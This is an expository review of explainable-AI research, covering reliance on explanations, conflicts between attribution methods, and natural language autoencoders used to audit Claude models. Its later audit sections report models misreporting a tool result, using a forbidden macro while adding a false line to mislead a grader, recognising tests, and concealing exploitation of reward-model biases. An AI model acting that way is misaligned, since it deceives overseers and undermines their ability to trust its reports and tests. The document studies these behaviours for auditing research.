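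The helpfulness ratings are especially relevant to felt understanding because participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided explanations were rated highest, at 83%, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after DeepSeek R1 had answered. R1's own reasoning traces were rated lowest. A trace may be an unfaithful explanation, but V3's arguments were not even an attempt by R1 to describe its own reasoning.

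When people rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling helped may make people less critical. Accepting an answer may also have led people to rate its trace as helpful, since they gave the rating after making their judgement and may have credited the trace with convincing them.

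Two-sided explanations are promising partly because they give people reasons to doubt the answer as well as to accept it. But the arguments are about whether the answer to a chemistry question is right, and do not describe how the model reached it. If further experiments confirm that such arguments help users catch errors, that would be an important benefit, but users would not understand the model any better.

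Other experiments also found that explanations can make people too willing to accept AI suggestions. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources or inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) concluded that good example-based explanations can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), gains in trust and in people's sense of understanding partly accounted for an increase in over-reliance. People who scored higher on a test of which features the AI used also relied on it more, but they made better decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 60 people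 in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well an AI was performing.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found a clearer benefit. Participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and some also saw the AI's proposed path through the maze. On hard mazes, seeing the path made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The greater benefit on hard mazes makes sense, since following a highlighted path is much quicker than finding one. Participants in the exam experiment had no similarly quick way to check the AI's answers, because an argument about chemistry is hard to check without knowing the chemistry.

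### Making better decisions

The final decision can improve even if people become worse at catching errors. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people either accept or reject its answer, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times \text{recall} + (1-a) \times \text{caught}.$$

Suppose people responded to one-sided explanations as they did in the exam experiment, but the AI was right 90% of the time instead of half the time. The explanations would raise their accuracy from about 59% to about 72%, even though they would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. An explanation that persuaded everyone to accept every answer would raise accuracy to 90%. A high score for the person and the AI together is therefore poor evidence that the person understands anything about the AI.

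*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) avoided part of this problem by studying cases where people and the AI together could do better than either alone. In experiments with more than 1,500 people, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net gain was minimal. None of the explanations did significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence.

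*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. AI support with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of AI support without explanations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI and explanations does better than about 70% of people working alone and about 54% of people who have only the AI's predictions.

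Even the smaller figure may be too high. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. This is good evidence that explanations usually add little to the accuracy of such decisions. It does not rule out large effects in particular settings, and Haag found that a few unusual experiments accounted for most of the variation between results. The analysis also did not measure whether people understood the models, since it counted only correct decisions.

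Incorrect explanations can harm people's performance even after they stop using the AI. Baer and colleagues review experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately incorrect ones. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations of architectural styles also left people less able to do the task alone afterwards. These participants seem to have learned something false about the styles and continued to believe it without the AI. Because the experiments used clearly wrong explanations, they do not measure the harm from the small inaccuracies more typical of methods like LIME.

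The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from factory inspection. Senoner and colleagues studied inspectors who used an AI to find faulty circuit boards. According to the text that Truss and colleagues showed their participants, heatmaps increased the share of faulty boards that inspectors caught from 82.0% to 93.0%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for faulty and good boards, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that the share of good boards inspectors recognised also rose, from about 95% to nearly 100%. Because inspectors improved on both kinds of board, the heatmaps did not simply make them more willing to reject boards or to agree with the AI. Inspectors worked just as quickly with the heatmaps as without them.

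These inspectors could look at the highlighted part of the board and see whether a component was missing or out of place. A misleading highlight would usually waste only a moment of their time. Baer's participants had no other way to find the right part of the curve, so they depended on an accurate one. The factory result is therefore a good reason to give explanations to people who can check what they point to. It does not show that the inspectors learned how the network detects faults, or that the same heatmaps would help someone who could not recognise a faulty board.

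## Surveys and interviews on how practitioners handle conflicting explanations

Most participants in those experiments saw one explanation at a time, but data scientists often apply several methods to the same prediction and have to decide what to do when the results differ. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this difficulty and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 said the methods had often disagreed.

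### What counts as a conflict

All but one of the data scientists thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, because LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides a prediction among the features. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

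Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision and give these four features as the most important, with a plus for those that favoured approval:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt (−) | debt (−) |
| 2 | income (+) | late payments (−) |
| 3 | late payments (−) | income (−) |
| 4 | savings (+) | age (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the two lists have in common:

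$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists. Income does not, so the score is 2/4. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only debt does, so the score is 1/4. Signed rank agreement requires both, and the score is also 1/4. The other two measures compare the order of the features the user cares about. If those are debt, income and late payments, the methods put two of the three pairs in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 2/3, and the rank correlation is 0.5.

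### How often methods conflict

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on models for tables, text and images. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four were based on derivatives: Gradient, which is the derivative that saliency maps show; SmoothGrad, which averages that derivative over noisy copies of the input; Gradient × Input, which multiplies the derivative by the feature's value; and Integrated Gradients.

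The amount of disagreement depended heavily on the data and the measure. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features, but two methods could pick the same 11 words in a different order and still score zero. Feature agreement between Gradient and Gradient × Input was 0.61. For images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, while the correlation between the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

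High feature agreement scores can also be misleading. One of the models predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, and the researchers compared the five that each explanation ranked highest. Any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71.

On the defendant data, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but neither of the first two agreed with either of the others. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a bank calculates an applicant's score by multiplying each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. If $\bar{x}_i$ is the average applicant's value, then

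$$\text{Gradient}_i = w_i, \qquad (\text{Gradient} \times \text{Input})_i = w_i x_i, \qquad \text{SHAP}_i = w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i).$$

For this model, SmoothGrad gives the same values as Gradient, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same values as Gradient × Input.

Explanations of the same score can conflict in their ranks and signs and still all be true. Suppose an applicant's score is twice their income in tens of thousands plus their years in the job. The applicant earns 30,000 and has worked for eight years, while the average applicant earns 20,000 and has worked for nine. Gradient ranks income first, by 2 to 1, because another 10,000 would raise the score more than another year would. Gradient × Input ranks years first, by 8 to 6, because years contribute more to the score. SHAP gives income +2 and years −1, because the applicant earns 10,000 more than average but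 has worked for a year less.

Neural networks are more complicated, but the results show the pattern one would expect if the methods measured different things. This may also explain the bankruptcy example. If the applicant had never been bankrupt, one method could correctly show that bankruptcy makes refusal more likely, and another that its absence made this refusal less likely. Other conflicts probably involve errors. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may make different errors.

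### How people choose

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, five pairs of explanations of the defendant model's predictions. Participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a conflict, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7% of the time.

About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. It would lead people to reject a true explanation whenever a model relied on something unexpected, which is when they most need to know. One participant distrusted Gradient because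 its explanations might hold only very close to the input, which is a better reason since it concerns what the method can show.

Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflicts, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The study's figure of 86% for participants who relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

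A newer survey suggests that the problem persists. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Most had used feature attribution, but they named 16 techniques for it. About half had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly half because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research. Fifteen people said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The survey did not repeat the 2022 questions about conflicting explanations, so it cannot show whether people now resolve these conflicts better.

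### Misreadings and the limits of self-reports

Practitioners can also misread an explanation when no other explanation conflicts with it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for common problems in data and models using two tools, SHAP and one that displays a type of model people can read directly. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them.

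*Explanation Navigator* examines how such mistakes arise, though its nine participants were members of the public. They looked at three explanations of an AI's decision about a credit card limit: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied. They correctly read what each one showed, but also drew conclusions it did not support. Four assumed from the SHAP values that raising a feature with a negative contribution would raise the score. Seven thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine judged importance from the shape of the curves.

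*Explanation Navigator* then tested 316 people online with either SHAP values or the curves. The correct answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the explanation and a short note about it recognised 28.7% of these with SHAP values and 16.4% with the curves. Others first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation could not answer their question and supplied one that could. They then took the test without the chatbot and recognised 65.7% and 60.6%. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". However, the chatbot groups spent longer on the study and had practised asking similar questions, which may account for some of the gain.

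The chatbot did not significantly change how easy people thought the explanations were to understand. Someone who confidently misreads a chart will also think it is easy to understand, so it is hard to interpret the 44% of Moshkovitz's respondents who said that explanations had helped them significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

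Self-reports are better evidence of what people do and find difficult than of what they understand, and people can report only the conflicts they notice. Of the five people in the 2022 study who said they had not encountered disagreement at work, three had not really paid attention to it. The nine interviews were more informative about understanding because they in effect tested it instead of asking participants whether they understood. The researchers knew which conclusions each explanation supported and asked participants to explain their reasoning.

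### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The conflicts so far have been between explanations of a single model. Explanations can also differ between models that are about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001. Suppose a bank trains two such models, and both refuse the same applicant, one because of her debts and the other because of her late payments. Both explanations can be true, because they are about different models. The applicant needs the explanation of the model the bank used to make its decision. The difference is a problem for the bank only if it wants to use the models to learn why people fail to repay loans.

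Chance events during training are enough to produce such models. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which neurons the training procedure temporarily switched off. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best, at most three percentage points. They calculated ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two of these networks disagreed. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, and was usually below 20% on a set of clothing images.

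The CIFAR-10 networks were right about 86% of the time, and two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most 28% of images. Ambiguity is higher because it counts every image on which at least one network in the pool dissents, so these figures do not mean that two typical networks disagree on half of the photographs. The result still matters to anyone affected by a model's decision, since retraining the model could change the outcome.

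Apicella and colleagues also compared attributions for inputs on which two networks gave the same answer, using the same overlap measure as feature agreement. Changing the starting weights generally reduced overlap more than changing the data order or which neurons were switched off. The difference was clear for tabular data but weaker for images. They caution that low overlap could come from an unreliable attribution method as well as from networks using different mechanisms.

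*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with real driving data. The study trained models to predict what a car would do from the objects around it. It compared 100 tree-based models whose performance differed by no more than 2%, and separately 32 neural networks, and found significant disagreement within each group about which features mattered. The paper suggests that this ambiguity comes from the problem as well as the models. That may be true of what the data can reveal about driving, but it does not make the explanation of any particular model ambiguous.

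### Choosing, averaging or showing

Practitioners can respond to conflicting explanations by choosing a method according to a stated criterion. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, which would rule out choosing a method because it is new or popular. Faithfulness is an obvious criterion, but tests of it can also conflict. In the bank example, a test that raised each feature slightly would favour Gradient, while one that replaced each with its average would favour SHAP. The user therefore has to decide on the question before choosing the test.

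Averaging the methods avoids having to choose between them but can produce a false explanation from true ones. Gradient gives the applicant's years in the job +1 and SHAP gives them −1, so the average is 0, which suggests that years in the job don't matter. Averaging one method across several models is more defensible. Apicella and colleagues recommend also reporting how much the models differ, so that the average doesn't hide it. If the bank averages the models' predictions too, the average of their SHAP explanations is exactly the SHAP explanation of the combined model, because Shapley values are linear. This requires using the same background data for every explanation.

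Developers can also train the model so that the methods conflict less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting them control the amount of disagreement during training. Less disagreement could make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. For the earlier model $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, LIME and all four derivative methods can give the same misleading value of zero.

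Another approach is to show users the conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that displays a model's if-then rules next to attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP. Users look for contradictions and judge them against what they know about the subject. Three specialists who tried it said it helped them identify influential features and avoid trusting predictions too much, although the one without a background in AI explanations had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions. Three people's opinions are little evidence that the interface improves understanding. Knowledge of the subject is also an uncertain guide to which explanation is faithful. For example, an expert on wolves would object to the snow explanation of the husky classifier, even though the error was in the classifier and not in the explanation.

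The nine participants interviewed for *Explanation Navigator* often kept to the explanation they found most intuitive when they saw all three together. Some ignored explanations that did not fit it, and others misread the explanations and took their apparent agreement as confirmation. People who are shown several explanations seem to need a clear statement of which question each one answers.

### Accepting the conflict

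Will Fleisher, who defended LIME's surrogates as idealizations, thinks the same idea can partly solve the disagreement problem. He argued this in a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, and was still presenting the argument in 2025. In an earlier conference abstract, *Idealization and Explainable AI*, he argues that the right idealization depends on the model and the audience, and that this should guide the choice of method. If so, two methods can simplify a model differently and both be useful.

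Veit argues in *Model Pluralism* that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of a phenomenon. For example, physicists use two conflicting models of the atomic nucleus and know what each is for. They treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid when they estimate the energy that holds it together, and as a set of particles in separate orbits when they explain why certain nuclei are unusually stable.

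Fleisher's comparison works well for Gradient and SHAP in the bank example. Gradient is for predicting the effect of a small change and SHAP is for comparing an applicant with the average, so a user who knows this has no conflict to resolve. The comparison works less well for LIME, whose results depend on the size of the neighbourhood the software samples. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what aspect of an explanation this setting is meant to control. Two LIME explanations with different settings may be answers to different questions, and the user may not know what those questions are. The surveys suggest that this is common, since many practitioners choose methods by popularity or habit rather than purpose.

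The comparison fails when two explanations have the same purpose, as when two programs calculate different Shapley values for the same prediction with the same background data. It also gives little reason to treat the networks in a Rashomon set as complementary. Physicists developed their two models of the nucleus to explain different things, whereas Apicella's networks differ because of random numbers. The networks' explanations may all be true, but nobody chose any of them because it was better suited to a particular question.

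## Reports from use in model audits and mathematical discovery

Most of the practitioners in those surveys had no way to find out which explanation was right. In a few reported uses, people found out by independently checking what an explanation suggested. The clearest case comes from pure mathematics, where the check was a proof.

### A theorem about knots

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent or stretched. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry in which one can measure volumes and lengths. Before 2021, mathematicians knew of no connection between the signature and these geometric invariants.

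Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a small neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of new knots, against a baseline of 25%, so there had to be some connection. To find out which measurements mattered, they gave each measurement $x_i$ the score

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

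where $L$ is the network's prediction loss and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of knots. This is the derivative behind a saliency map, averaged over the whole dataset.

The three measurements that scored highest describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, the surface is a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length $\lambda$. The other runs around the knot and is described by a complex number $\mu$. The three measurements are $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$. A new network that received only these three did as well as the original. This was a real test of what determines the signature, because accuracy would have dropped if the other measurements had held anything essential. But the first network might still have used other measurements as well.

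The attribution supplied only a shortlist. The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope,

$$\text{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. It turned out to be roughly twice the signature $\sigma(K)$. For a knot known as 12a52, $\lambda$ is 27.72 and $\mu$ is $-1.28 + 0.51i$, which gives a slope of about −18.6, and twice the signature is −16. A linear model that used only the slope matched the original network's 78%. The first conjecture was that the gap is never large compared with the knot's hyperbolic volume:

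$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2.$$

The conjecture was false, although several large datasets supported it, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random ones with more. The team built counterexamples from braids, and *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why they exist. Twisting together three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8 with each full twist, so the gap between them grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so with enough twists the gap exceeds the conjectured bound for any choice of constants.

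The theorem they eventually proved has an extra term:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here $\text{inj}(K)$ is the injectivity radius, which is small when the geometry contains very short loops. Heavy twisting creates such loops, so the bound loosens where the first conjecture failed. The injectivity radius had also scored fairly high in the attribution.

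The network does not appear in the proof, so the theorem would be true even if the attribution had been unfaithful. A perfectly faithful attribution would not have made the first conjecture true either. The attribution was valuable for discovering the theorem, not for justifying it. The mathematicians came to understand knots better, but nothing in the work shows that anyone understood how the network made its predictions.

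### How natural language autoencoders work

People who audit language models can rarely prove anything of this kind. They want to know why a model did something odd, preferably before a company releases it. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, give them paragraphs to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each one from copies of the model under study, the target model:

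1. The target model reads a text, and software records the activation $h$ at one layer and one word, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target model, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ made up of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer in question, reads only $z$ and produces a guess $AR(z)$ at the original activation.
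4. Training adjusts both copies to make the guess closer.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer guesses. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained,

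$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what one would get by guessing the average every time.

Neither formula measures whether $z$ is true. A description could score well even if it were gibberish, as long as the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries in ordinary English and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being prompted to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer's way of describing thoughts therefore comes partly from another model's guesses.

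The team also checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words ordinarily mean. This gives more reason to read the descriptions as ordinary English, but they could still be false.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. It also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and says that the company tries to corroborate findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

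### Audit cases with outside checks

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the reply early and almost never named others. The researchers suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

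Those examples existed whether or not any description was accurate, so they are a good check on the suspected cause. They are a weaker check on the claim that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, because a model trained on such data might only have learned that certain cues tend to come before Russian text.

In another case, the model had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. A circuit graph, made by the technique behind the addition finding, supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. The descriptions also referred to deception,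 but only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. That interpretation is reasonable, but the graph does not test it, because it traces only where the number came from.

The rhyme experiment tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote one of them, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

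$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in this model.

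Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. In a further experiment, the system prompt told the model that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and added the resulting vector at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed "reward" to "penalty" without asking for odd numbers, so the result is harder to explain as the model repeating the edited text. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

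One of the most striking audit findings had less support. During training, a model called Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line of code declaring that it had not. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The transcript shows the macro and the false line, but the purpose appears only in the descriptions. The follow-up reward experiment makes this kind of hidden reasoning more credible, but it doesn't confirm it here because it used a different model in a much simpler setting.

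### False details in the descriptions

The descriptions in these cases also contained confabulations. Some of those for the couplet quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims about the input text and check each one against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

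Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true, so the researchers read for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. This rule is sensible for claims about the input, where they tested it, but it is unknown whether it also works for claims about what the model is thinking. A verbalizer that describes suspicion regardless of what the model is thinking would also produce repeated claims.

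The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. False claims that were close to the subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, which may explain why the rate didn't fall even though deleting a true claim usually did more harm than deleting a false one. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a passage gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell, and the description offered "Gellell" and "Ellzell". Both are wrong, but either could help a reconstructor get closer to the right activation than no name at all.

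Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. These percentages are not rates of proven falsehoods, because they include claims that the text neither supports nor rules out, and another language model did the judging. Given only the description, a language model could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, so a description can be very informative even when most of its claims lack support.

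Part of the trouble may be that the reward overlooks some kinds of information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this to east or west. If all the arrows have length 1, the lowest expected loss the reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. East and west average to zero, so the loss is 2, exactly what it would be with no description. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

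Lek and colleagues propose a method called Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy arrow points north-east, for example, the original could have pointed north or east, and the reconstructor uses the description to choose between them. On the three open models, the method kept most of the gains in usefulness and lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 84% to 72% for Qwen. Most claims still lacked support, and the new reward, like the old one, does not require descriptions to be true.

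### Whether a model suspects a test

Developers put models through staged situations to see how they behave. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model recognised the test. Models sometimes say that they suspect they are being tested. When a model suspects this but does not say so, researchers call it unverbalized evaluation awareness. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion, but a description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

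This kind of claim is the hardest to check because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often the descriptions suggested awareness and tested whether the measure changed as it should. They took 50 random words from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test. Even if only one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the raw rates.

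They made three such comparisons:

- *Tests and ordinary use*: Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations whose users had allowed their use in training.
- *Steering*: the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt. Adding this vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
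- *Realism*: they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Together these make it very likely that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use and that the descriptions reflect this difference, but they do not establish that the difference reflects a belief. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing a prompt's artificiality or a benchmark's formatting would respond to the same manipulations in the same way. One description was counted as aware although it only described the text as consistent with the format of the coding benchmark. A model could recognise that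 format without believing that it was being tested at that moment.

Steering is the most specific of the three because its vector comes from a statement about testing. In evaluations where the model's output sometimes expressed suspicion, subtracting the vector made this less frequent, which links the vector to something that affects the model's behavior. But the vector may represent the topic of testing as well as a belief about the present situation. Comparing realistic prompts that mention testing in passing with artificial prompts that don't mention it would help separate these possibilities.

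The measure also missed awareness that the model stated openly. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model stated its suspicion. This was partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response, but even descriptions of words right next to the stated suspicion did not reflect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the measure as a way to compare tests, not as an estimate of how strongly a model believes anything. If the measure finds no awareness, an auditor should not take that as evidence that the model was unsuspecting.

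### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's objection applies beyond evaluation awareness. They argue that a successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words that produce the activation, such as "sorry", and also gives its purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. In that case, deleting the purpose would not change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstruction.

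They also argue that the usual safeguard of treating descriptions as hypotheses fails where people most need it. People can test descriptions in cases like the language switch, but there may be nothing to test them against when they concern hidden objectives or strategic deception in a real model.

The best reply is that the case for the method never rested on reconstruction alone, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, and that the edits are its strongest part. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description changed the model's choices in the direction the words implied, and a description that merely labelled the activation would have given no reason to expect that. Šekrst and Geld answer that the state could be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, and need not be a belief about rewards. That is true, but an auditor who wants to predict or change behaviour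 may not need to know which it is. For that purpose, the model's output after the edit, rather than the reconstruction score, verified an important part of the description.

Defenders of the reply can also cite a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

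This is a real advantage, although the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. Two features of the set-up probably helped it. First, the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor who did not know what to look for would not know which layer to choose. Second, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the invented study. When a description named the study, the verbalizer might have produced the name from what it had learned instead of reading it from the activation. The name was correct either way, but the description would be a good account of what the model was doing at that moment only if the name came from the activation.

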